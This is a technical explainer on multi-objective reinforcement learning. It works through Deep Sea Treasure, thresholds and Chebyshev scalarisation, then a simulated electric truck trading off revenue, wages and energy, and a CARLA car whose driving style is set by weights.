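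Deep Sea Treasure proves that weights can miss most of a front, but we can't infer from it how common such fronts are in real problems. The front curves inwards because of the treasure values, and researchers have also used values that make it bulge outwards, in which case weights can in principle find every policy. The default version in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, is now one of these convex ones, according to the library's *Deep Sea Treasure* page, though the concave map is still available as an option. Two papers that report results on "Deep Sea Treasure" may therefore have tested fronts of different shapes. Cassimon and colleagues also think the original game is too simple to represent practical problems, because ordinary methods can solve it with a table of about 240 numbers.

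### Tossing a coin between the extremes

Random mixtures, which beat the regional train in the commuting example, also offer a good reply on behalf of weights here. Suppose the submarine goes for the farthest treasure on eight dives out of nine, chosen at random, and for the nearest on the ninth. On average a dive takes

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 19 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 = 17 \text{ steps and brings back } \tfrac{8}{9}\times 124 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 \approx 110.3.$$

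The policy that always takes 17 steps brings back 74. A similar random choice also beats every other middle treasure, and the last column of the table gives the average treasure collected in each case. The policy can make this choice within the game. At the starting square, one move leads straight to the smallest treasure and another leads towards all the rest, so the policy only needs to choose randomly there.

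Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works in general. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, and policies that may act at random but remember nothing beyond the current state. Take any two such policies, with value vectors **V**¹ and **V**², and any α between 0 and 1. Then some single policy of the same kind has the value vector

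$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{V}^{1} + \alpha\,\mathbf{V}^{2}.$$

The set of achievable value vectors is convex, meaning its edge has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal value vector is best under some choice of non-negative weights. Lu and colleagues present this as correcting a belief, held for more than a decade, that the set is irregular and that weights therefore miss part of the front.

The theorem is compatible with the failure in Deep Sea Treasure. Once random policies are allowed, the eight middle treasures drop off the Pareto front, because mixtures beat them on both objectives on average. Weights still don't select these treasures, but they are no longer optimal.

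Whether that helps depends on the user. A salvage company that dives every day and can spend an average of 10 steps per dive can choose between the two extremes at random, with equal probability, and collect an average of 62.5 per dive. This is nearly four times what it would get by always going for the 16. For a diver with air for exactly 10 steps, a longer dive is worth nothing. The same random choice is then worth nothing half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5, while going for the 16 is worth 16 every time. In the terms used earlier, SER fits the company and ESR the diver, as well as a passenger who can stand only so much motion sickness on one trip. The game itself contains no chance, so the two criteria can differ only for policies that randomise.

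Some users may also object to randomness itself. An operator who has to explain a bad outcome will probably not want to say that it came from a random choice. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) accept that mixtures can overcome the limits of linear weights where random or changing policies are acceptable, but they study only fixed, non-random policies because some applications may permit nothing else.

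Even the salvage company can't single out the mixture with 17 steps by choosing a weight. At a price of 6.83 per step, the two extremes and all their mixtures tie, and at any other price one of the extremes is best. The company has to calculate the proportions itself. Lu and colleagues show that this is typical. Almost all weights lead to corners of the front, and the few that lead to an edge make all points on that edge equally good.

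To fix this, they add a bonus for acting unpredictably to every objective. This rounds off the corners, so that each set of weights has one best point and a small change in the weights moves it only slightly. The resulting algorithm, CAPQL, earned higher weighted rewards than earlier methods with linear weights on four simulated robots. But learning is unstable if the bonus is too small, and on one robot the largest bonus they tried lowered the final performance. The bonus also makes behaviour more random, which doesn't help the diver.

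### Thresholds with a priority order

The diver's preference is easy to state without weights: stay within 10 steps, then get as much treasure as possible. In this approach, called thresholded lexicographic ordering, the user ranks the objectives and sets a minimum for those at the top. The agent discards any action expected to miss a minimum and compares the remaining actions on the next objective. With limits from 1 to 19 steps, the agent can reach all ten treasures, and most people would probably find a limit easier to name than the amount of treasure a step is worth. *gTLO* (2022) implements this approach with deep neural networks and tests it on the concave version of the game and on a simulated metal-forming process.

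As with the product utility earlier, the state has to include a running total, here the number of steps used so far. With a limit of 14 steps, a submarine that reaches a square on the way to the treasure worth 50 after 6 steps can still reach the treasure in time, but one that reaches the same square after 12 steps cannot.

Thresholds can also turn a tiny error into an arbitrarily large loss, as Ding and colleagues point out. With a weighted sum, an agent that slightly overrates an action and picks it by mistake loses only a little. But if the limit is 18 steps, the right choice is 74, and an agent that underestimates the farthest route by a single step will go for the 124 and break the limit.

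They studied this in a two-step game called Space Traders, where chance does play a part. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can go directly, take a slower indirect route or teleport. The user wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of missions. The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. A standard multi-objective learner, which tracked expected past rewards, ended up with that policy in one run out of twenty.

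This happens because the success rate is measured over the whole mission, while the agent decides one leg at a time. Flying out directly loses the ship one time in ten, but at planet B the agent has not yet collected any reward for success, whichever way it came, so it has no record of the risk already taken. The direct route home exceeds the 88% limit when considered alone, so the agent takes it. It then has to compensate by taking the slow route out, which meets the limit but takes longer than necessary. When Ding and colleagues reduced the size of the learning updates over time, so that lucky and unlucky streaks mattered less, all twenty runs settled on this second-best policy.

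Ding and colleagues tried three repairs. Penalising lost ships directly gave the right answer in all twenty runs on the original game, but not after they added one more stop to the map. Keeping statistics on all missions, including those that never reached planet B, also worked every time on the original game but failed on another variant. Making the agent commit to a complete policy before take-off worked in nearly every run on every variant. Space Traders has only nine complete policies, so they can all be listed, but that is impossible for even a small grid, since 50 squares with four actions in each give about 10³⁰ policies. Ding and colleagues suggest that future work look at methods that adjust the policy as a whole instead of valuing one action at a time.

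These problems affect users who set a limit on an average in a game of chance. A submarine that counts its steps avoids them in Deep Sea Treasure, because a route there takes the same number of steps every time.

### Distance from a target

Chebyshev scalarisation keeps the weights but changes the formula. It starts from a target **z** that combines the best result on each objective, usually plus a small margin. In Deep Sea Treasure, leaving out the margin, that would be a treasure of 124 in a single step, which no policy can deliver. A policy's score is its largest weighted shortfall from the target,

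$$\max_{o}\; w_o \,\lvert V_o - z_o \rvert,$$

and the lowest score wins. Since only the worst shortfall counts, being superb on one objective can't make up for being terrible on the other, and middling policies get their chance.

For example, with a weight of 0.15 on treasure and 0.85 on time, the treasure worth 50 falls short of the best values by 74 in treasure and 13 in steps. These shortfalls become 11.1 and 11.05 after weighting, and the larger one, 11.1, is its score. The farthest treasure scores 15.3 because it takes 18 extra steps, and the nearest scores 18.45 because it is worth so little. The treasure worth 50 has the lowest score of all, so it wins, but only when the weight on treasure is between about 0.12 and 0.18. A search that varies the weight in steps of 0.1 would miss this range.

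The calculation compares whole dives, but a learner that applies the formula at each square can go wrong. When the weight on treasure is lowered to 0.07, the best whole dive is the one to the treasure worth 16. After eight steps, the submarine is next to it. If the learner counts only the steps still to come, the 16 scores 7.56 and the 50, six steps away, scores 5.18. Lower scores are better, so the submarine passes the treasure the user wanted. The same error would then take it past the 50 and the 74 to the bottom.

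This may be partly why the formula did so poorly in Shah and Jeewa's experiment, where the learner's scores ignored past rewards. With eleven weight settings, it found three of the ten policies: the two extremes and one other, which varied between runs. Shah and Jeewa also tried both formulas on Four-Room, a harder grid game in which the agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true front is unknown. Linear weights found 12 different solutions with 64 settings, while the Chebyshev formula found only 9. Switching formulas therefore doesn't guarantee a better set, even though Chebyshev scores can find policies that weighted sums can't.

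*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) applies the Chebyshev formula to the concave game more carefully, with three additions. The network receives the rewards collected so far as an input, which deals with the miscount. The method moves the target as the agent discovers better results. An archive saves a copy of each undominated policy so that later training can't erase it. These additions require a larger input, more storage and a separate search for each set of weights.

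Theory has developed more slowly. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to combine a Chebyshev method with a guarantee on how much experience it needs, and they describe their work as a first step. The guarantee concerns Pareto-stationary policies, which no small adjustment can improve on every objective at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto front, because a large change might still do better.

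### Learning the whole front

The remaining approach uses no formula during training and looks for every undominated policy. Pareto Q-learning stores a list of possible outcomes for each action in each square and deletes those that others dominate. At the start of Deep Sea Treasure, the list for the move to the smallest treasure has one outcome, and the list for the move away from it has the other nine. When the user picks an outcome, the agent follows the moves that lead to it.

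In Shah and Jeewa's comparison, this method found nine of the ten policies in a single training run and levelled off after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the methods with weights. Those nine are the whole discounted front, although Shah and Jeewa count the missing policy, which reaches the 24 treasure in 13 steps, as a failure. At their discount rate, the 24 is worth 6.78 by the time the submarine reaches it, while the 16, four steps closer, is worth 6.89. The 16 is therefore better on both treasure and time.

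The lists grow with the number of squares, actions and undominated outcomes. Shah and Jeewa could not run the method on Four-Room because of the lists' size.

A neural network can replace the lists. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains one network that takes the user's desired outcome as input and learns from past runs which actions led to such outcomes. It recovered all ten points of the concave front, whereas one of the methods it was compared with found only the two extremes. The diver can ask it for a treasure worth 16 in 9 steps and get that. But Ding and colleagues note that the approach is limited to environments without chance. Elsewhere, a run may have ended well by luck, and copying its actions won't reliably bring the same result.

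Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, instead splits the search for the front into a series of single-objective problems. Each round sets a reference point and looks for a policy that beats it on all objectives. In Deep Sea Treasure, with a reference of 20 treasure in 15 steps, the search would find the treasure worth 50. With a reference of 60 in 15 steps, it would find nothing and could then rule out every target at least as demanding. Röpke proves that this process converges to the true front and bounds what it may still be missing at any stage. The thesis scores policies in each round with functions related to the Chebyshev formula. It allows for agents that remember past rewards and never act at random, which is what the diver needs. But the guarantees depend on a solver that reliably finds a suitable policy when one exists, and each round can require a full training run.

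## A truck that weighs safety, time and energy

Weights suit road freight better than Deep Sea Treasure because a haulier can put a price on most of what matters. The driver earns an hourly wage, electricity has a price per kilowatt-hour, and a customer pays for the delivery. Deepthi Pathare, Leo Laine and Morteza Haghir Chehreghani, of Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo, have trained simulated trucks with rewards based on such prices, first as a single number and later as a vector.

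### One reward, tuned by hand

*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) trained a truck to drive 2,200 m along a highway among 15 cars. The reward, measured in euros, added 2.78 on arrival and subtracted 50 per hour for the driver, 0.50 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and 1,000 if the truck crashed, nearly crashed or left the road.

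At these prices a perfect trip makes a profit of 0.46 euros, but the agent didn't learn to earn it. It drove at 2.39 m/s and reached the end in 3.6% of runs. Multiplying the revenue by 10 lowered the completion rate to 1%. Multiplying it by 36 raised the average speed to 18.24 m/s and the completion rate to 98.8%. Wages and electricity then came to 3.58 euros a trip, less than the 3.85 euros the truck cost when the simulator's standard driver models controlled it.

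But 36 times 2.78 euros is about 100 euros, so the agent trained as if the customer paid 100 euros for a job worth 2.78. Like the shifting weights that He and colleagues used on language models, the factor of 36 helps training but doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. The team also tried leaving the revenue unchanged and dividing the wage and energy costs by the distance covered in each step, which raised the completion rate from 2.5% to 73.25%. Introducing the costs one at a time, a technique called curriculum learning, made little further difference.

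In the licentiate thesis *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, Pathare (2026) gives these problems with tuning and convergence as the reason for separating the objectives.

### The highway and the reward in euros

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) presents the newer agent. The agent drives a 44-tonne electric truck with a top speed of 25 m/s along 3,000 m of three-lane highway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The other vehicles, mostly cars and some trucks, follow the simulator's standard driving models.

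The agent has eight actions. Three set the time gap to the vehicle ahead to 1, 2 or 3 seconds, two raise or lower the desired speed by 1 m/s, two start a lane change to the left or right, and one changes nothing. Conventional control software turns the chosen speed and gap into accelerations ten times a second. In the earlier study, which used a simpler reward, dividing the work this way cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 29.4% to 1.6%.

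At each step the truck receives three amounts in euros:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \begin{pmatrix} 4.41\, I_{\text{arrival}} - 1000\, I_{\text{collision}} \\[2pt] -\tfrac{50}{3600}\,\Delta t \\[2pt] -0.50\, e_t \end{pmatrix}$$

Each *I* equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, Δt is the length of the step in seconds, and *e* is the electricity used, in kilowatt-hours. The first amount is trip revenue less the cost of a collision, the second is the driver's wage, and the third is energy. The revenue is about 20% above the lowest possible running cost. The collision cost is the same as in the earlier study, where it represented the own-risk payment, the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays.

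One weight-conditioned policy serves all users, with one weight for each amount.

### Which weights to train on

Drawing training weights at random wastes time on weights for which the agent already has a good policy. The linear support method chooses the weights more carefully. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) used it with deep neural networks in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

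Suppose training has produced two policies with value vectors (8, 1) and (2, 6), and let *w* be the weight on the first objective. The first policy scores 8*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*, and the second scores 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 4*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 5/11. The second policy is better below this weight, and the first is better above it. A weight where the best available policy changes, such as 5/11, is called a corner weight. The extremes, here 0 and 1, also count as corner weights.

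The search for improvements only needs to check weights at the corners. Roijers and colleagues point out that each policy's score is a straight line in the weights, so the best score available from a finite set of policies is a chain of straight segments that meet at the corners. The best score achievable by any policy is also a maximum of straight lines, so its graph only bends upwards. The gap between the two graphs over any segment is therefore greatest at one of the segment's ends. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) state as a theorem in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* that the user who loses most from being limited to the current set has weights at a corner.

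In the example, the next training run uses 5/11, where both policies score only 4.18. Suppose it finds a policy worth (6, 5).

| Weight on the first objective | (8, 1) | (6, 5) | (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | **6.00** |
| 1/5 | 2.40 | **5.20** | **5.20** |
| 5/11 | 4.18 | **5.45** | 4.18 |
| 2/3 | **5.67** | **5.67** | 3.33 |
| 1 | **8.00** | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The new policy ties with the first at 2/3 and with the second at 1/5, so these weights replace 5/11 as the corners. To decide between them, Mossalam and colleagues assume that each earlier run found the best policy for its weights, and calculate how well an undiscovered policy could score. Such a policy can't exceed 8 on the first objective, 6 on the second, or a score of 5.45 at 5/11. Within those limits it could score up to 6.44 at 2/3, a gain of 0.78, and up to 5.76 at 1/5, a gain of 0.56. The next run therefore uses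 2/3. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) combines this rule with a multi-objective version of PPO, the algorithm that also trains the truck.

The assumption is unreliable for neural networks, since training may stop well short of the best policy. Alegre and colleagues tested a method that used the optimistic rule on Deep Sea Treasure with little training time per round. The method kept adding poor policies to its set and then prioritized the wrong weights. Their own method, GPI-LS, ranks the corners by how much it can gain from policies it already has.

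### Combining policies the agent already has

Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, builds a new policy out of a set Π of old ones without any further training. It needs action values: **q**(*s*, *a*) is the total reward on each objective that the agent should expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows a given old policy from then on. For a user with weights **w**, the combined policy is

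$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s;\mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Suppose the truck is behind a slow lorry and has two stored policies, one fast and one energy-saving. For this user's weights, overtaking is worth 0.5 if the truck then follows the fast policy and 0.3 if it follows the energy-saving one. Staying behind the lorry is worth 0.2 with the fast policy and 0.4 with the energy-saving one. The highest value is 0.5, so the truck overtakes. It repeats the comparison at the next step, where the energy-saving policy may give the highest value. If the action values are exact, this combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy for any weights, and it can be better than all of them because it can switch between them.

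GPI-LS trains next at the corner where the combined policy outperforms the best single policy by the most. Alegre and colleagues prove that if every training run finds the best policy for its weights, the method finds a convex coverage set in a finite number of rounds. If the runs only come within ε of the best, the final set is also within ε of the best for every choice of weights.

The truck's algorithm learns action probabilities instead of action values, so Pathare and colleagues build their version of GPI from the probabilities. A probability measures how strongly a policy prefers an action to the alternatives in the same state, not how much money the action will bring in. One policy may give overtaking a probability of 95% because its other options are even worse, while another gives staying in lane only 60% because it has several good options. A rule that chose the higher probability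 would overtake, even if staying in lane would earn more. This version of GPI is therefore a heuristic. It may still pick useful training weights, but Alegre and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

### Training with separate advantages

The learner is a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. An actor gives the probability of each action, and a critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Both take the state and the weights as input.

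1. The truck drives with the chosen weights for 2,048 actions, and the program stores the states, actions and reward vectors.
2. The critic estimates the value of each state separately for the three objectives. From these estimates the program calculates each action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. In its simplest form this is

$$\mathbf{A}_t = \mathbf{r}_{t+1} + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbf{V}(s_t).$$

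3. The program merges the three advantages using the weights. Suppose that speeding up has the advantages (0, 0.04, −0.05), because it saves wages and uses electricity. With equal weights the sum is slightly negative, so training makes the action less likely. With weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) it is 0.014, and training makes the action more likely.
4. The actor changes its probabilities to increase

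$$\min\big(\rho\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}\big),$$

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.30 gains nothing from going above 0.36 in this round. The limit stops a few lucky trips from overturning the whole policy.

5. The critic moves its three estimates closer to the rewards that the truck actually collected.

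The actor also keeps a separate set of action scores for each objective. According to Pathare, the weights merge the objectives only in the loss, the quantity that each update is meant to reduce. Huang and colleagues tried similar late merging on walking robots.

### A filter on lane changes

The agent isn't free to change lanes whenever it likes. The truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s and a lane is 3.2 m wide, so the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, and for much of that time the truck blocks both lanes. Before it can start, a fixed rule projects the positions of the nearest vehicles forward at their current speeds. There must be enough room ahead in the old lane until the truck has left it, enough room ahead in the new lane both on entry and at the end, and enough room behind in the new lane on entry. The minimum gap is

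$$s_{\min} = s_0 + T v + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}},$$

where *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill, *T* a safe time gap, *v* the speed of the vehicle behind, Δ*v* the speed at which it is closing in, and *a* and *b* are limits on acceleration and braking.

If a check fails, the program sets the probability of that lane change to zero, and the actor chooses among the remaining actions. This is called action masking. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) showed that training with a mask still follows a valid gradient, so the updates still push the policy towards higher reward. It also found that masking kept working as the number of forbidden actions grew, whereas agents penalized for forbidden actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

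That work focused on games, where the rules determine exactly which moves are impossible. The highway filter relies on a forecast, so a permitted lane change can become dangerous if a car brakes hard just after the check.

The filter applies at every setting of the weights, so an operator can't save a few seconds by having the truck squeeze into a gap that is too small. In effect, the design puts a minimum level of safety first and lets the user trade off what remains, much like the thresholds in the previous section. This seems right for a public road, where people in other vehicles have no say in the weights.

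### Three roads

Pathare and colleagues tested the trained agent on an empty road, in medium traffic (15 vehicles per kilometre) and in heavy traffic (30 per kilometre). In each case, they ran it for five episodes with each of 500 evenly spaced weight vectors and kept the undominated results.

| Traffic | Policies on the front | Those that arrived in all five runs | Lowest cost among these | Average speed at that cost |
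|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 3.74 euros | about 21 m/s |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 3.90 euros | 20.8 m/s |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 3.77 euros | 19.4 m/s |

(The cheapest policy in heavy traffic also covered a slightly shorter distance than the one in medium traffic, which explains most of the difference in cost.)

On an empty road one can work out the best steady speed with a pencil. Driving faster shortens the driver's shift but increases air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed. An hour of the driver's time costs as much as 100 kWh of electricity, so time is worth 100,000 watts. The truck's shape, its frontal area and the density of the air combine into a drag factor of 7.2. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

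$$v^{*} = \sqrt[3]{\frac{100{,}000}{7.2}} \approx 24.04 \text{ m/s}.$$

Driving 3,000 m at that speed costs 1.73 euros in wages and 1.95 euros in electricity, or 3.68 euros in total. The agent's best policy comes within 2% of that total.

It does so at about 21 m/s, though. The policies closest to the calculated optimum average 23 m/s and cost 4.15 euros, while the calculation gives 3.68 euros for a steady 23 m/s. Acceleration may explain the difference, because the calculation assumes a constant speed. Bringing 44 tonnes from 20 to 24 m/s takes about 0.54 euros' worth of electricity, far more than the few cents saved by cruising faster. If the truck joins the road below its best cruising speed, a slower trip may be cheaper over such a short distance.

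The front for the empty road also has a large gap. Two policies average less than 2 m/s and never arrive, and the next one averages 19 m/s. Pathare and colleagues' explanation is only partly right. They say that faster policies dominate the ones in between, because slowing down from a high speed adds a lot to the wage bill and saves little energy. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the truck needs to average 15 m/s to arrive. A slower truck earns nothing, still incurs the driver's wages for the full time and uses more electricity than one that hardly moves, so such policies are pointless. But a truck at a steady 16 m/s would arrive, at a cost of 2.60 euros in wages and 1.46 in electricity. The slowest policy on the front that arrives costs 2.20 and 1.63. Neither dominates the other, so the front should contain policies at these speeds. The agent either didn't learn them or had few weights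 under which they were best.

The discount factor may be part of the reason. The agent trains with γ = 0.98 per action, so revenue that arrives after 125 seconds shrinks from 4.41 euros to 0.36. The costs begin at once, so they shrink much less. The table compares a steady trip at 24 m/s with standing still for 200 seconds, with all three amounts simply added up.

| Total in euros | Drive at 24 m/s | Stand still |
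|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.73 | −2.78 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.84 | −1.20 |
| γ = 0.98 | −0.99 | −0.68 |

With equal weights, the truck earns more total reward by driving than by standing still if future rewards aren't discounted. But at the discount factor used in training, an agent at the start of the road does better by staying where it is. This may help explain why policies that barely move appear on all three fronts.

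In traffic, the gap is filled by policies that reach the destination on only some runs. One policy in medium traffic averages 5.0 m/s and finishes one run in five. Its averages and standard errors are consistent with one normal trip at about 19 m/s and four runs in which the truck barely moved. As with the coin toss between the tram and the boat, no single trip resembles the average, and a customer waiting for a delivery would care about the individual trips.

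### How safe the policies are

The fronts exclude any policy that collided in its five runs, so they don't show how many of the 500 weight settings led to a crash. Five runs are also a weak test of safety, since a policy that collides on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five trips without a collision.

Even if the truck had a reliable safety record, much of the credit would belong to the lane-change filter and the software that keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. Measuring how much the network itself has learned about safety would require switching the filter off and counting the collisions. The 2020 work on masking gives some reason for optimism, since its agents still behaved usefully after the mask was removed, but a useless move in a game is much less serious than a bad lane change. The earlier truck agent offers a rough comparison, since its study describes no such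 filter. Even with the revenue multiplied by 36, that truck crashed or left the road in 0.8% of runs.

### Against a DQN baseline

Pathare and colleagues also compared their agent with the original form of GPI-LS, which learns action values with a deep Q-network (DQN). They scored both on 50 sampled weight vectors. After 500,000 training steps, choosing the best available policy for each weight vector gave an average weighted return of 0.34 for the new method and −0.16 for the baseline. When each agent had to use the policy it produced for the requested weights, the averages were −0.30 and −22.7. A single collision costs 1,000 euros before weighting, so a few crashes could account for most of the baseline's loss. The new method took about 30 hours to run 750,000 steps, compared with 35 for the baseline.

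The new method clearly did better on this task, but the comparison doesn't show whether the heuristic form of GPI was the reason. The two agents also use different learning algorithms, and the baseline's, DQN, had already been the weakest of three in the team's single-reward study. The baseline also kept its original settings, which nobody had tuned for trucks. A fairer test of the heuristic would be to train the same PPO agent on randomly drawn weights.

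The gap between 0.34 and −0.30 also matters to an operator, because for many weights the network can produce a better policy than the one it outputs when given those weights. An operator can benefit from trying several settings and comparing the actual bills.

### When the plain sum is not enough

Once every goal has a price in euros, an operator who wants to make money can add them up with equal weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives an example of linear utility in which each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market, and this fits wages and electricity well. A single-reward agent would be enough for a haulier whose prices match those in the reward and never change, provided the agent could learn the task.

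Changing prices are the best argument for adjustable weights. If the price of electricity doubles to 1 euro per kilowatt-hour, the best steady speed falls from 24.0 to 19.1 m/s. The operator can account for this without retraining by giving energy twice the weight of each of the other two amounts. Halving the cost of time has the same effect on speed. That could easily happen, since a fully self-driving truck may carry no driver, and the only cost of time would then be that of keeping the vehicle and its cargo on the road.

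An operator may also need unequal weights to compensate for the training set-up. With a discount factor of 0.98, equal weights undervalue the revenue at the end of the trip, and a higher weight on the first amount would partly correct this. The factor of 36 made a similar correction for the earlier agent. Here, the operator can look for the correction after training and judge the results by their undiscounted cost.

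Safety is harder to adjust. The own-risk payment of 1,000 euros leaves out most of the harm that a crash does to other people. Seven seconds of the driver's wages cost about 0.10 euros, so a manoeuvre that saves seven seconds is worth it as long as it adds less than one in 10,000 to the chance of a collision. Many operators, and most other road users, would reject that trade-off. But collisions and revenue share one weight, so doubling it raises the cost of a crash to 2,000 euros and also doubles the reward for arriving, which leaves the ratio between them at about 227 to 1. To change the ratio, a designer would have to make collisions a fourth objective or set a higher collision cost and train again.

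No choice of weights will help an operator whose truck has to catch a ferry. Like the diver with a limited supply of air, the operator needs to set a limit, in this case a deadline, and then find the cheapest trip that meets it.

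## Cars whose driving style is set by weights

A passenger who wants gentler corners can't base the weights on a market price, as a haulier can with electricity. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a simulated car that drives from camera images and takes four weights for driving style as an input. Other researchers also use weight-conditioned policies, but they give random weights to large numbers of simulated drivers, mainly so that a policy in training meets every kind of traffic.

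### A fixed core and four styles

Surmann and colleagues' car drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns with traffic and changing weather. Ten times a second, the policy receives a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, its last three actions, the speed limit and the direction of the next point on its route. The image is segmented, so each pixel shows a kind of object, such as road or vehicle, instead of a colour. The policy then outputs a steering change and a pedal signal.

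At each step the simulator returns five rewards:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \left(r^{\text{core}},\ r^{\text{agg}},\ r^{\text{comfort}},\ r^{\text{speed}},\ r^{\text{eff}}\right).$$

The core reward covers what any passenger would want. It rewards progress along the route and braking when something is in the way, and it penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane markings and speeding. The passenger's weights, which sum to one, apply only to the four styles: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. As with the truck's lane-change filter, the user can't adjust basic safety, although the filter blocks a manoeuvre outright while a penalty only discourages it.

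The reward for efficiency is

$$r^{\text{eff}} = (1-u)\cdot\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\cdot\left(1-\frac{a}{a_{\max}}\right),$$

where *u* is the pedal signal (1 at full throttle), *v* the speed and *a* the acceleration. A car at half its maximum speed, with light throttle (0.2) and a tenth of its maximum acceleration, earns 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. At full throttle it earns nothing, and it also earns nothing when it stands still. The formula is a stand-in for fuel economy, since nothing in it measures fuel.

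The researchers also defined the other styles themselves. The aggressiveness reward increases with strong acceleration and fast turning, minus a penalty for switching rapidly between throttle and brake. The comfort reward starts at 1.2 per step and decreases with abrupt changes in speed, steering, throttle and acceleration. The speed reward is highest when the car matches a target speed based on the speed limit.

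The core reward favours some driving styles whatever weights the passenger chooses. On a clear road it includes the speed reward, and it also penalises abrupt steering and throttle. The car is therefore rewarded for speed even when the passenger puts no weight on it, which narrows the range of styles on offer. Some of this built-in preference is necessary. A car that never moved would collect the full 1.2 per step for comfort, but the core's penalty of 3.5 for needless idling outweighs that reward.

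### Matching value estimates to the weights

In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli addressed changing preferences with an agent that kept a small store of policies and chose from it whenever the weights changed. Abels and colleagues later replaced such a store with one deep network that takes the weights as an input. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras published a more recent method of this kind, PD-MORL (preference-driven multi-objective reinforcement learning), in 2022 and tested it on benchmarks with simple, low-dimensional states. Surmann and colleagues adapted PD-MORL to camera images. They point out that an earlier camera-based car with several objectives needed retraining for every set of weights.

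The version they use builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. It has an actor and two critics, which, like the truck's critic, value each objective separately. PD-MORL makes two additions.

The first is an extra loss that depends on the angle between the weights and the critic's estimates **Q**:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{Q}\rVert}.$$

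During training, the penalty grows with the angle between the user's weights and the estimated scores. In the commuting example, Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the metro scores (9, 2), so the two vectors are only 1.5 degrees apart. The river boat scores (2, 9), which is 63 degrees from her weights. The loss is therefore lower for estimates whose balance is closer to the one the user asked for.

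But the best policy for a user doesn't always have the smallest angle to their weights. Ben's weights are (0.3, 0.7). The regional train's scores are 6.5 degrees from them and the boat's are 10.7 degrees away, yet the boat gives him a higher total. A loss based on the angle to the raw weights would pull the estimates towards the wrong option. PD-MORL instead passes the weights through an interpolator, a function that maps them into a normalised space, and its loss compares the estimates with the result.

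The second addition is to reuse stored experience under other weights, as Abels and colleagues did. The car can then learn from a corner it took hard for one passenger what a passenger who prefers comfort would dislike. The new weights don't have to match the trade-off the car achieved, so this avoids the narrowing that affected the hopping robot.

### What the weights changed

Surmann and colleagues tested each of the four weights at six levels from 0 to 1, drawing the other three at random so that all four summed to one. They drove 20 episodes at each level, 480 in total, all in one urban scenario, and used significance tests to compare the lowest and highest levels.

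More weight on speed made the car faster on average, and more weight on comfort made it slower. Aggressiveness raised the average acceleration and the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and is felt by passengers as a jolt. Comfort lowered the jerk, and efficiency slightly lowered the acceleration. All of these effects were significant at the 0.001 level. Efficiency had no significant effect on speed, as one would expect, since its reward falls to zero when the car stops.

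A single right turn at a T-junction illustrates the size of these effects. With all the weight on comfort, the car averaged about 2 m/s and its sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s². With all the weight on aggressiveness, its sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s². The speed-focused car reached a top speed of 4.1 m/s, or about 15 km/h.

Each weight moves the behaviour in the intended direction, at least between the extremes. This is a fairly easy test, because most of the measurements are closely related to the rewards. Acceleration is part of the formula for aggressiveness, and jerk is part of the formula for comfort. Nobody rode in the car or watched a recording to judge whether the comfortable setting felt comfortable.

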